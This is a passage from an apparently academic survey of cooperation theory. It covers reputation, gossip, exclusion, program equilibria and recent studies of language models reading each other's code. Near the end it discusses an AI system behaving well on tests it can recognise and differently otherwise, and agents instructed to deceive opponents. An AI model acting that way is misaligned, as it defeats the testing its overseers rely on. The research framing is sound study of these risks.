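Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, examined eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, that are known to sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. When opinions were private and people made errors of perception, most of these rules were no longer stable. Even when one of them did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

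Simple standing does well in the table because all observers approve of an agent that helps, whatever they think of the recipient, so any disagreement about an agent ends when it helps. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) proved that when opinions are private, simple standing can be evolutionarily stable but stern judging cannot.

This does not settle the question for the running game, where the benefit of help is five times its cost. With 1% errors, agents who follow simple standing earn about 4.92 per round. An agent that helps everybody would earn 4.95, because it never refuses help and so avoids refusals that others might misread. Unconditional helpers have this advantage whenever the benefit is more than about twice the cost. If they replace the agents who discriminate, cheats can spread.

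Gossip can make observers' opinions agree again. Suppose that observers follow stern judging and that, after each round, each has some chance of replacing its own opinion of a person with that of a common source. If the chance is 20%, the rate of help settles at 75%, compared with 50% without gossip. It settles at 94% if the chance is 50%, and at 98% if it is 80%. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) derives the minimum amount of gossip needed for cooperation. In its model, consulting a single source and exchanging views with random peers are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are suitably adjusted.

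Murase and Hilbe (2024) attribute the difference between shared and private judgement to how closely opinions are correlated. They prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent. Under stern judging, agreement can matter more than accuracy. When everyone believes the same source, the rate of helping stays at 95% even if that source is wrong 5% of the time. When observers judge privately, the rate ends up at 50% even if each is wrong only 1% of the time.

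That holds for random mistakes, but a source that favours its friends or slanders its rivals misleads everyone at once, leaving no dissenting opinions to expose the bias. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that biased gossip can support or undermine cooperation, depending on its direction and strength.

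## When is exclusion a weak punishment?

A bad record harms an agent only if others act on it, usually by refusing to deal with that agent. Most cheats who lose their partners have something else to fall back on, and the better that alternative is, the less they have to fear from exclusion. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that an excluded agent would die.

### Adding the outside option

Let W be what an agent earns per round after the others have excluded it. In the swap version of the running game, an agent with nobody to trade with keeps its own item, so W is 1. An agent that finds other partners earns more. Since a member in good standing earns 5, exclusion lowers its payoff by 5 − W per round, and the deterrence condition (without false alarms) becomes

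1−δ ≤ δ × d × (5 − W), or W ≤ 5 − (1−δ)/(δd).

The table shows the highest outside option at which exclusion still deters cheating.

| Detection probability d | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.89 | 4.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| 0.05 | −15 | 2.78 | 4.80 |
| 0.02 | −45 | −0.56 | 4.49 |

When half of all defections are detected and δ is 0.9, an agent that could earn 4.7 elsewhere still does better to stay honest. If only one in twenty is detected, an outside option of 3 is enough to make cheating worthwhile. A negative figure means that exclusion deters cheating only if it leaves the agent worse off than having nothing.

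### Varying the outside option in the laboratory

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, tested what happens when leaving a partnership becomes more attractive. They had 291 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 4/5 chance that each further round would count. Partners chose high or low effort, then saw only whether their joint project had succeeded. It succeeded 98% of the time if both chose high effort, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. On average, partners earned $1.47 each if both chose high effort and $1.15 each if neither did. If only one did, that partner earned $0.75 and the other earned $1.75.

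In most versions, either partner could end the partnership, and both then received a fixed amount per round.

| Outside payoff | Cooperated in round 1 | Partnerships active in rounds 2–5 | Cooperated in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to leave | 48.5% | 100% | 36.1% |
| $0.75 | 62.8% | 97.0% | 51.2% |
| $0.95 | 82.8% | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| $1.05 | 63.2% | 74.9% | 37.1% |
| $1.25 | 60.2% | 75.8% | 36.8% |
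| $1.35 | 53.3% | 74.1% | 31.1% |

(The rows for $0.95, $1.05 and $1.35 come from a single session each.)

If both partners leave after the first failure, the threat of leaving deters defection as long as the outside payoff is no more than about $1.31. At $1.35, equilibrium theory predicts that both will leave immediately, but more than half the participants began by cooperating. Higher outside payoffs reduced cooperation in later rounds mainly because more partnerships had ended by then. Among partnerships that were still active, the outside payoff had no significant effect on cooperation.

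Participants often left when the outside payoff was $1.05, although mutual defection would have earned them $1.15 on average. Wilson and Wu suggest that some of them disliked risk, because mutual defection paid only $1 in nine rounds out of ten.

In these versions, leaving gave both partners the same amount, so it punished the victim as much as the cheat. Wilson and Wu also tried splitting the money unequally. When $1.25 went to whoever ended the partnership and $0.75 to the other, the vast majority ended it at the first opportunity. When a neutral judge gave the $1.25 to the more cooperative partner, cooperation was very high and partnerships rarely ended. The average outside payoff was the same in both cases, so the difference came from who received the larger share.

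### Leaving as a punishment

When agents can leave freely, a defector can escape retaliation, but its victims can leave too. In *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, Vanberg and Congleton (1992) simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an exit option. One program never defected and left as soon as its opponent defected. It competed successfully against various others, including tit-for-tat. An agent that follows this rule suffers at most one defection per partner and never has to defect to punish.

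The option to leave a group does not necessarily favour cheats. In *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) found in experiments that cooperators did not leave more often than defectors. They had derived the opposite prediction for people who care only about money, because cooperators earn less than defectors in the same group, so a modest outside option should attract cooperators first. In *Help, harm or avoid?*, Congleton and Vanberg (2001) found in three-person simulations that exit reduced the potential gains from free-riding, because members could escape from groups that worked badly.

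### Cheats who always find a new partner

Exclusion by a former partner does little to punish a cheat that can immediately find another partner who knows nothing of its past. If everyone else in the running game cooperates from the first round with each new partner, an agent that defects and leaves after every round earns 6 per round, more than the 5 it would earn by staying honest. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) explains that no equilibrium can therefore have everyone cooperating from the start of each new partnership.

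One remedy is to begin every partnership badly. Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) studied a trust-building phase, in which new partners defect for a fixed number of rounds before they start cooperating. A cheat that leaves has to go through this phase again. If it lasts T rounds, a new partnership is worth

W = 1 + 4δᵀ

per round. The phase has to be long enough to bring W below the limit for deterrence. With δ at 0.9, this requires:

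| Detection probability d | Rounds of mutual defection needed | Value of a new partnership |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.62 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 2.72 |
| 0.02 | no number is enough | – |

Honest agents also have to go through the phase with every new partner, even if they lost the last one through no fault of their own. When detection is poor, this uses up much of what they could gain by cooperating.

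New partners can reduce the loss by trading on a small scale instead of refusing to trade. In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray 2023), partners can cooperate at any level between nothing and the maximum. Anyone who leaves a partnership starts another under the same social norm, so the norm itself has to make starting over a punishment. Ghosh and Ray calculate how much value must be lost at each fresh start to deter cheating, and show that partners can lose exactly that amount by increasing cooperation gradually.

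In the running game, suppose that partners can trade a fraction x of the usual amount. Mutual cooperation then pays each of them 1 + 4x, and a lone defector gets 1 + 5x. If δ is 0.9 and every defection is detected, a first trade of 72% of full size is small enough to deter defection. The smaller first trade lowers each partner's payoff by the equivalent of 0.11 per round, compared with 0.40 for a whole round of mutual defection. If only half of all defections are detected, the first trade can be at most 44% of full size.

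Lenders in Pakistan's Chambar district behave in much this way, giving new clients a small "testing loan", according to research that Ghosh and Ray cite. Evidence from Kenya also fits the idea that partners have more to protect in older relationships. When political violence disrupted supplies, rose exporters made smaller cuts to promised deliveries for clients they had dealt with longer.

### Why not skip the cautious start?

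Two new partners who trust each other would both gain by trading at full size immediately. As long as everyone else still starts small, neither would cheat, because a cheat would have to start small again with someone new. But every other pair has the same reason to skip the cautious start. If they all do, a cheat can start again at full size with a new partner, and exclusion no longer deters cheating.

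Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes the cautious start as a bond that partners post by accepting smaller benefits at first. She finds that new partners are not tempted to skip it if they are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray get a similar result by assuming that some agents habitually cheat.

Suppose that 15% of agents looking for a partner are habitual cheats, δ is 0.9, and every defection comes to light. In the first round, a patient agent has less reason to protect the partnership than it will have later, because it knows there is a 15% chance that the partnership has no future whatever the agent does. It would prefer to cheat in a full-sized first trade, and its partner can work this out. The largest first trade that does not tempt it to cheat is about 91% of full size. Once both have cooperated in that trade,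 each knows that the other is not a habitual cheat, and they can trade at full size from then on.

If only 5% were habitual cheats, a patient agent who started again would lose less than the 0.11 per round needed to deter cheating, so full cooperation would not last. In this example, it lasts only if at least about 12% are habitual cheats. Habitual cheats exploit others, but they also make new partnerships risky enough for patient agents to value the ones they have.

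To test whether the option to leave helps or harms cooperation overall, Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents whose strategies changed by mutation and selection. The agents had no information about a new partner's past. Averaged over a wide range of settings, cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave. The exact figure depends on the range chosen, but cooperation was at least as high with leaving as without it in every setting.

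They attribute part of the increase to sorting, because cooperative agents stay together and leave defectors. Leaving can also help cooperation start in a population of defectors. Where every agent always defects, one that leaves after defecting does as well as the rest, so its strategy can spread by chance. If it does, a newcomer that defects once, stays, and then cooperates with any partner that also stays can start to spread. So defectors' freedom to leave rules out immediate cooperation, but it can still make cooperation more common.

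### A new name

An online seller with a bad reputation can sometimes open another account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied such easily replaced pseudonyms in 2001. In their model, as Pei describes it, agents can either reveal their whole record or erase it and start over.

If the community trusts newcomers as much as established members, a cheat loses nothing by changing its name, and W is 5. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". This includes honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

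Dues can take the form of an entry fee. In the running game, cheating gains 1 and forces the agent to buy a new name in the next round with probability d. The fee deters cheating if it is at least 1/(δd). With δ at 0.9, that is 2.2 when half of all defections are detected and 22 when 5% are. An agent that expects joining to raise its earnings from 1 to 5 per round gains 40 in total, so it would pay even the higher fee. If fewer than 2.8% of defections are detected, the fee would have to be more than 40 and nobody would join.

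Charging dues for a new name burdens honest agents less than a cautious start with each new partner. An agent with a public record pays only once, because it can show that record to later partners. Dues paid to existing members also stay within the group, whereas a round of mutual defection loses the gains from cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick propose instead that a trusted intermediary give each person one free name that cannot be replaced. Newcomers then don't need to be treated worse than established members, because they can't have cheated under another name. The scheme works only if the intermediary can recognise someone who applies twice.

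### When exclusion hurts those who impose it

A threat of exclusion does not deter cheating if the other agents would rather take the cheater back. If two agents have no other partners and one cheats, both would gain by calling off the punishment. The firms in Green and Porter's model would likewise gain by calling off a price war.

In the running game, the victim can forgive some defections and still deter cheating. With W at 1 and δ at 0.9, a 2.8% chance that cheating leads to permanent exclusion is enough. If the victim detects half of all defections, it must punish at least 6% or so of those it detects. If it detects one in twenty, it must punish at least 56% of them. With W at 4, it must punish at least 22% if it detects half, and if it detects one in twenty, even punishing every one it detects doesn't deter cheating.

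Partners may renegotiate, agreeing to abandon a punishment that hurts them both. According to Ali, Miller and Yang (2023), this does not weaken group enforcement when everyone can see past actions. When agents observe only their own dealings, renegotiation between two partners can weaken enforcement, but the loss is relatively small in large communities. There is no loss if a single principal deals with many agents who can talk to each other.

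Victims may also have a reason not to report cheating. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016), Ali and Miller consider a community in which members learn about cheating only from each other, so others can shun a cheat only if the victim reports it. The victim has just lost a partner, so it has less to lose from being excluded itself, and it may prefer to say nothing and cheat someone who still trusts it. If guilty members are excluded permanently, this temptation is so strong that no two partners can cooperate more than they could without the community's help. Exclusion can support more cooperation if the community eventually readmits the guilty.

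### Members who can do without the group

Exclusion is a weaker punishment when outsiders also benefit from cooperation. Firms that agree to reduce pollution can expel a member that keeps polluting, but they cannot deny it the cleaner air. Suppose an excluded agent keeps its own item, worth 1, and still receives a share s of the 5 that members get from each other, so that its outside option is 1 + 5s. Outsiders do as well as members when s is 80%, but exclusion stops deterring defection before s gets that high. With δ at 0.9, it deters only if s is below about 76% when half of all defections are detected, and below about 36% when one in twenty is detected.

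Exclusion is also weak near the end of an agent's dealings, because the agent has few rounds left to lose. A fine works better then, if someone can collect it immediately. If half of all defections are detected, a fine of 2 cancels the gain from cheating for any δ. This may explain why Congleton and Vanberg found that punishment was critical to the success of shorter joint enterprises, especially when members could direct it at the offender.

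A strong agent may earn nearly as much alone as it does in the group. If W is 4.5 and one defection in twenty is detected, the agent will stay honest only if membership is worth at least 6.72 per round. Its partner could transfer 1.72 per round to it and keep 3.28, which is still more than the 1 the partner would otherwise get. This can preserve cooperation, but the agent that needs cooperation less gets more from it.

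### Merchants, expulsion votes and severed ties

The best-known historical case for exclusion is Avner Greif's study of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants around the eleventh-century Mediterranean who entrusted goods to agents in distant ports. Many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. Greif argued that the traders hired only one another as agents and that none of them would hire anyone who had cheated a member.

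He also explained why a merchant would join a boycott over somebody else's loss. An agent with a good name will find other work if its present job ends, provided it stays honest. A known cheat has no such prospects to lose, so a merchant would have to pay it more to keep it honest. The merchant therefore saves money by joining the boycott and hiring an agent in good standing.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012. They argued that the letters contain little evidence of collective punishment, and that the traders used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif defended his interpretation in a reply the same year. The economic argument does not depend on who is right, but the case is much weaker evidence for exclusion if courts were also enforcing agreements.

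In a laboratory experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), participants in a public goods game could vote to expel members of their group. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what participants had available, and groups earned significantly more than those without expulsion. The researchers controlled what happened to people after expulsion, so the result is strong evidence that exclusion can work where members have good reason to fear it. It is weaker evidence about groups whose expelled members can join another group.

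Spiekermann asks whether exclusion can work without a vote. In the second model in his thesis, agents in a network repeatedly play public goods games with those they are linked to. Contributions are anonymous, but agents can influence who they play with in future by cutting links. In one simulation, 25 cooperators and 25 defectors shared 100 links, and both types cut links readily. The two types ended up completely separated. They can also separate completely when only cooperators cut links.

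Exclusion is harsh in such a network because defectors are left with only each other to play with, which would earn them 1 per round in the running game. They would earn more if new cooperators who had not yet learned to avoid them kept arriving.

### Honest agents shut out by mistake

Choosing partners by reputation can also fail when reputations are inaccurate. In *Choosing Opponents in Prisoners' Dilemma* (Engseld and Bergh, 2005), agents observe how often others tend to cooperate, then pair up with the most cooperative partner who will accept them. If their observations are perfect, an agent can attract cooperative partners only by being equally cooperative, and nearly everyone cooperates when the payoffs are like those of the running game.

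When observations are noisy, an agent can defect slightly more often than the rest without attracting noticeably worse partners. It earns more, so agents like it spread and cooperation gradually declines. If observations are accurate enough, full cooperators eventually return, because the defectors have become easy to tell apart from them, and cooperation rises and falls in cycles. Cooperation disappears if observations are too noisy.

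Noise also leads a community to exclude some honest members. Suppose that after each round the community excludes a defector with probability 50% and an honest member with probability 5%, and that δ is 0.9. If an excluded member's partners can easily replace it, only that member suffers. The table compares permanent exclusion with the shortest exclusion that still deters defection.

| Outside option W | Shortest exclusion that deters | Honest member's payoff with that length | Honest member's payoff if exclusion is permanent |
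|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 round | 4.83 | 3.76 |
| 3 | 2 rounds | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 4 rounds | 4.87 | 4.69 |
| 4.5 | 10 rounds | 4.89 | 4.84 |
| 4.7 | none deters | – | – |

Permanent exclusion does the most harm to honest members excluded by mistake when the outside option is poor. In that case, one round outside is enough to deter cheating, so any longer exclusion harms them needlessly. When the outside option is good, exclusion has to last longer to deter cheating, but a mistaken exclusion also does less harm.

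Even with the best length of exclusion, honest members get a payoff of at most 4.89, the same ceiling as for joint punishment when bad signals are ten times as likely after a defection. A group can exceed this only by making fewer mistakes or by compensating the members it wrongly excluded. To compensate them, it must discover its mistakes afterwards, and permanent exclusion makes that harder because an excluded member has no further chance to show that it is honest.

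## Can agents cooperate by reading part of each other's code?

An agent that has to prove its honesty through its conduct needs time to do so, and an agent excluded by mistake may never get that time. A computer program could instead show its partner its source code, which would let the partner see the program's disposition before either of them moves.

Game theorists model agents that read each other's code by having each agent submit a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's text as input, then cooperates or defects in a single game. As with Capraro and Halpern's translucent players, an agent gains nothing by switching to a program that defects more often if the switch raises its partner's chance of defecting by at least a fifth as much as its own.

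### Programs that recognise their own kind

The simplest program of this sort cooperates if the partner's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both agents submit this program, each gets 5. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Neither agent therefore gains by changing its program alone. Moshe Tennenholtz, who developed the idea in 2004, called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

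In *The Visible Hand of Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson (1988) examines Gauthier's constrained maximizers and arrives at something similar, a rule called Selfsame Co-operation. Al cooperates with anyone committed to Selfsame Co-operation with Al, and Betty's rule is the same with her own name in it. Danielson writes the rule in something close to Prolog, a language in which one rule can look up another without carrying it out. This avoids Mintoff's problem of two agents waiting for each other, because Al only has to check that Betty's commitment has the right form, and Betty does the same with his.

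Comparing texts avoids the regress in the same way. Block gives a working example, a short Windows script that compares two files and cooperates only if they match. It compares the text because no general procedure can determine whether two differently written programs do the same thing. If a program has no access to its own text, a programmer can write it to reproduce that text, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains.

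Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to a copy of the program makes the original defect against it, even though the copy still behaves the same way. Exact matching detects every cheat, but it also mistakes independently written honest programs for cheats, so two programmers who both wanted to cooperate but worked separately would almost certainly end up with mutual defection.

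### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A more tolerant program looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied this program under the name DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The partner's code doesn't have to be written in a particular way, and no partner can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

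The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, since each seems to need the other's decision first. The answer comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of that exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove the statement, and both copies cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough.

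DupocBot has a mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the programs must do opposite things. DupocBot must be the one that defects, since nobody can exploit it. CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof that DupocBot will defect, and would get 0 in the running game.

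Because DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate, it can also defect against a program that would have cooperated. If the partner cooperates only because its own search for some proof has failed, DupocBot has to prove, within its maximum proof length, that that search fails. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem in logic.

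Programs that can read each other have done badly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which entrants could write any program and each program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

### Running the partner's program

A program can also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the partner playing against it and copies the partner's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates immediately. Each program before it in the chain copies that move, so both programs always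 cooperate.

Suppose the partner submits a different program, which cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q, and the partner's expected payoff is

5[ε + (1−ε)q] + (1−q) = 1 + 5ε + q(4 − 5ε).

This rises with q as long as ε is below 0.8, so the partner does best by always cooperating. An agent that always defects gets 1 + 5ε.

| ε | Payoff to a constant defector | Payoff to Oesterheld's program against it | Average number of simulations in a chain between two copies |
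|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A low ε gives less away to defectors but takes more computing. Two copies get 5 each at any ε.

The method fails if the partner can tell a simulation from the real game often enough, because it can then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. With ε at 0.05, a partner that never mistakes the real game for a simulation gains by defecting once it recognises more than 79% of simulations.

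### Paying to simulate

In the running game, a forecast of the partner's move is useless by itself, because an agent scores 1 more by defecting whatever the forecast. A forecast is more useful to an agent deciding whether to trust another. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one agent can give up some of its payoff to simulate another.

The restaurant example from the discussion of reputation shows how this can work. In a single meeting, the customer expects low effort and orders the cheap dish, so she and the restaurant each get 1 instead of the 2 and 3 that high effort and the expensive dish would bring. Suppose now that a program chooses the effort, and the customer can pay c to learn its choice before she orders.

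If the customer always paid to simulate the restaurant, it would always make a high effort, and she would be wasting her money. If she never did, it would always make a low effort. There is an equilibrium in which she simulates half the time and otherwise orders the expensive dish without simulating. The restaurant makes a low effort with probability c, which is just enough to make simulating worthwhile. When c is 0.1, the average payoff is 2 for the restaurant and 2.7 for the customer.

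This equilibrium disappears if c is above 0.5, because the customer would rather order the cheap dish than risk the expensive one. Low effort with the cheap dish remains an equilibrium at any c. Simulation makes trust possible here, but as in Frank's model of inspection, some cheating has to continue, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to check.

### A noisy reading of the partner's code

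So far each program has seen its partner's whole text. Block and Levine study agents that get only partial information about it. Each agent chooses a code of conduct, which specifies how it will play and how it expects its partner to play. It then receives a private signal of whether its partner has chosen the same code. The signal indicates a difference with probability f when the codes are the same and with probability d when they differ.

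Suppose the code is to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. If both agents follow it, each defects with probability f, so the expected payoff is 5(1−f) + f, or

5 − 4f.

An agent that always defects instead gets 1 for certain, plus 5 whenever its partner misses the difference, for a total of 6 − 5d. Following the code is at least as good when 5 − 4f ≥ 6 − 5d, or

d ≥ 1/5 + 4f/5.

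| False alarm rate f | Lowest d that sustains cooperation | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 24% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 36% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 3.0 |

The condition is the same as Gauthier's threshold when everyone is constrained. However, Block and Levine's agents choose a code before they see any signal and cannot abandon it afterwards. Block and Levine therefore assume that an agent will act on a disposition that was advantageous to adopt, whereas Gauthier had to argue for this.

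### Weak reading in a long relationship

Agents need much less accuracy when they play repeatedly. Suppose there are no false alarms and both agents know they will play T rounds. They receive their signals once, before the first round. The code now plays grim trigger after a good signal and defects in every round after a bad one.

Two agents who follow it earn 5T in total. The best way to cheat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. If the partner misses the difference in codes, the cheat earns 5T + 1. If the partner notices, it defects from the start, so the cheat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or T − 1 altogether. Cheating does not pay when

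5T ≥ (1−d)(5T+1) + d(T−1), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(4T+2).

| Rounds | Lowest d that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.25% |

(The formula applies from two rounds upwards. In a single round the cheat defects at once, so it never gets the 0.)

Reading code and repeating the game support cooperation better together than either does alone. Repetition alone fails when both agents know which round is the last, because of backward induction. But a plan to defect in the last round is already in the agent's code in round one, where the partner may notice it. In a single meeting, reading has to be fairly accurate to deter defection, because a partner that notices the plan can withhold only one round of cooperation. A longer game requires less accuracy, because the partner can withhold cooperation in every round, while the defector still gains only 1.

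These very low figures hold only if there are no false alarms. With f at 5% and ten rounds, honest agents following the same code average 4.63 per round, and d has to be at least 11%. More rounds hardly help, because a false alarm at the start ruins the whole relationship. However long the game lasts, d has to be at least the chance that one or both members of an honest pair receive a false alarm, which is 9.75% here.

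In a larger group, an agent may be able to read the code of only a few others. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, Block and Levine (2016) assume that agents who can read a code read it perfectly and can publicly announce what they saw. Cooperation is then possible if at least two others can read each agent's code. If only one could, a cheat could accuse that witness, and the rest could not tell which accusation was true. A second witness breaks the tie by also accusing the cheat. Witnesses report truthfully because an agent's code also determines what it announces, so an agent that planned to lie would be following a different code, which others could detect.

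### How similar is similar enough?

Inspection might instead produce a single number that measures how different two programs are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies games in which each program sees only this number and chooses its action based on it. Philosophers have long asked whether one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, and these games extend the question to partners that are only similar.

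Suppose agents cooperate when the measured difference is below some cut-off. An agent can then cheat slightly by using a stricter cut-off, so that it defects in a few more borderline cases. If this makes it defect 10 percentage points more often, it gains unless its partner becomes at least 2 points more likely to defect. A measure that detects only large differences therefore allows agents to slide gradually into defection.

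The measure also has to reflect what the programs do. Changing a single line can turn a cooperative program into one that always defects, but a measure that counts edits would still rate the two as almost identical. Exact matching would treat two programs as different even if the only change were an added comment, which doesn't affect behavior.

Duclaux and colleagues tested both kinds of measure with a library of eight programs. Each program scored 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Instead of its partner's code, each program received a signal listing the programs it might be facing and the probability of each. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would normally cooperate with was above a set threshold, which the researchers call its caution. They varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about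 the partner's identity that the signal removed.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and a measure based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With caution at 0.5, 14% transparency was enough for cooperation under the measure based on behaviour, and 7% was enough under the one based on text. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at full transparency.

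The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on what is assumed about the pairings whose outcome is an open problem. The opposite assumption still gives full cooperation at high transparency, but without a single threshold. Agents also had to choose from the library, so they could not write a new program to fool the measure.

### Language models as readers

Large language models can read code without having to prove anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. In the hardest version, the researchers removed all comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was still right 84% of the time. Models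 did worse on strategies that involve chance.

If a reader were equally accurate with cooperative and uncooperative programs, 84% accuracy would mean a detection rate d of 0.84 and a false alarm rate f of 0.16. At that false alarm rate, Block and Levine's condition for one meeting requires a d of only 0.33. But overall accuracy does not show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms. The models may also have been trained on the strategies, which came from a public library, and the programmers who wrote them were not trying to mislead a reader. Newer models may well read code more accurately, but they can also write more deceptive code.

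Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs and could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them.

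Programs written in the first round examined the opponent's code the most, and later programs did so much less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The agents were still reacting to each other, since a second model classified only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Much of the code reading was now done by the agents rather than by the programs they wrote. In a ten-round game, a program can also respond to its opponent's moves, so inspecting the opponent's code is less necessary.

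In simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where successful types spread, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, plain payoff maximisers displaced both types.

In Glass's game, each strategy is a short text in ordinary English rather than code. One player sees the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and determines what the deciding player's strategy requires. With the sum and utility scale Glass uses, a share is worth about five times as much to the recipient as it costs the giver, almost the same ratio as in the running game.

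Mirror, a strategy that shares with exactly those that would share with it, came first of nine. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last, because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything. When Mirror meets itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and taking, as with Mintoff's two constrained maximizers. In the model, the two copies share, although the logic doesn't require it.

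The ranking depends on which nine strategies Glass included, but one of his observations applies more widely. A strategy loses about five times as much each time others wrongly classify it as selfish as it does each time it wrongly shares with someone. A strategy therefore benefits from being easy for others to read, as well as from reading them accurately.

### Is the code on show the code that runs?

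In Glass's game, the model that reads a strategy also carries it out, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another. Program games prevent this too, because a referee runs the programs that the agents submit. Outside such games, a firm could show its partner a cooperative program and run a different one, and the partner could not detect the switch by reading the published code more carefully.

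The partner would need a way to check which program is running. In a single meeting without false alarms, a one-in-five chance of exposing a substitution is again enough, provided the partner finds out about it while it can still withhold cooperation.

Many AI agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that other agents cannot make sense of these weights. Feeding one network's weights into another would take an impractical amount of computing, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Agents can still compare weights to check that two networks are identical, but this is as fragile as exact matching of programs. Even identical networks may behave differently if their owners give them different instructions.

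Lin and colleagues propose that agents instead act through readable source code, which a language model writes and revises in response to the partner's code. Their method solved several coordination games and a foraging task in which agents must work together. Agents in such tasks have little reason to mislead each other, so these results do not show how well the method would work in a prisoner's dilemma.

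Inspectors can also test a network's behaviour without understanding its weights, but Duclaux and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Suppose each agent can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but takes whatever action the agent prefers. Then, if agents do not choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without inspection. In the running game, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

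Testing can miss such replacements, because a system can behave well on every test input and differently on all others. Tests deter this only if the system cannot distinguish them from real dealings. If it can, more tests of the same kind will not make detection more likely.

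## Do AI language models cooperate when reputations are all they have?

An agent that cannot check which program its partner is running can still look at records of how the partner has treated others. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such records are enough to make language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, testing them alongside other arrangements that can sustain cooperation.

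### Records compared with other arrangements

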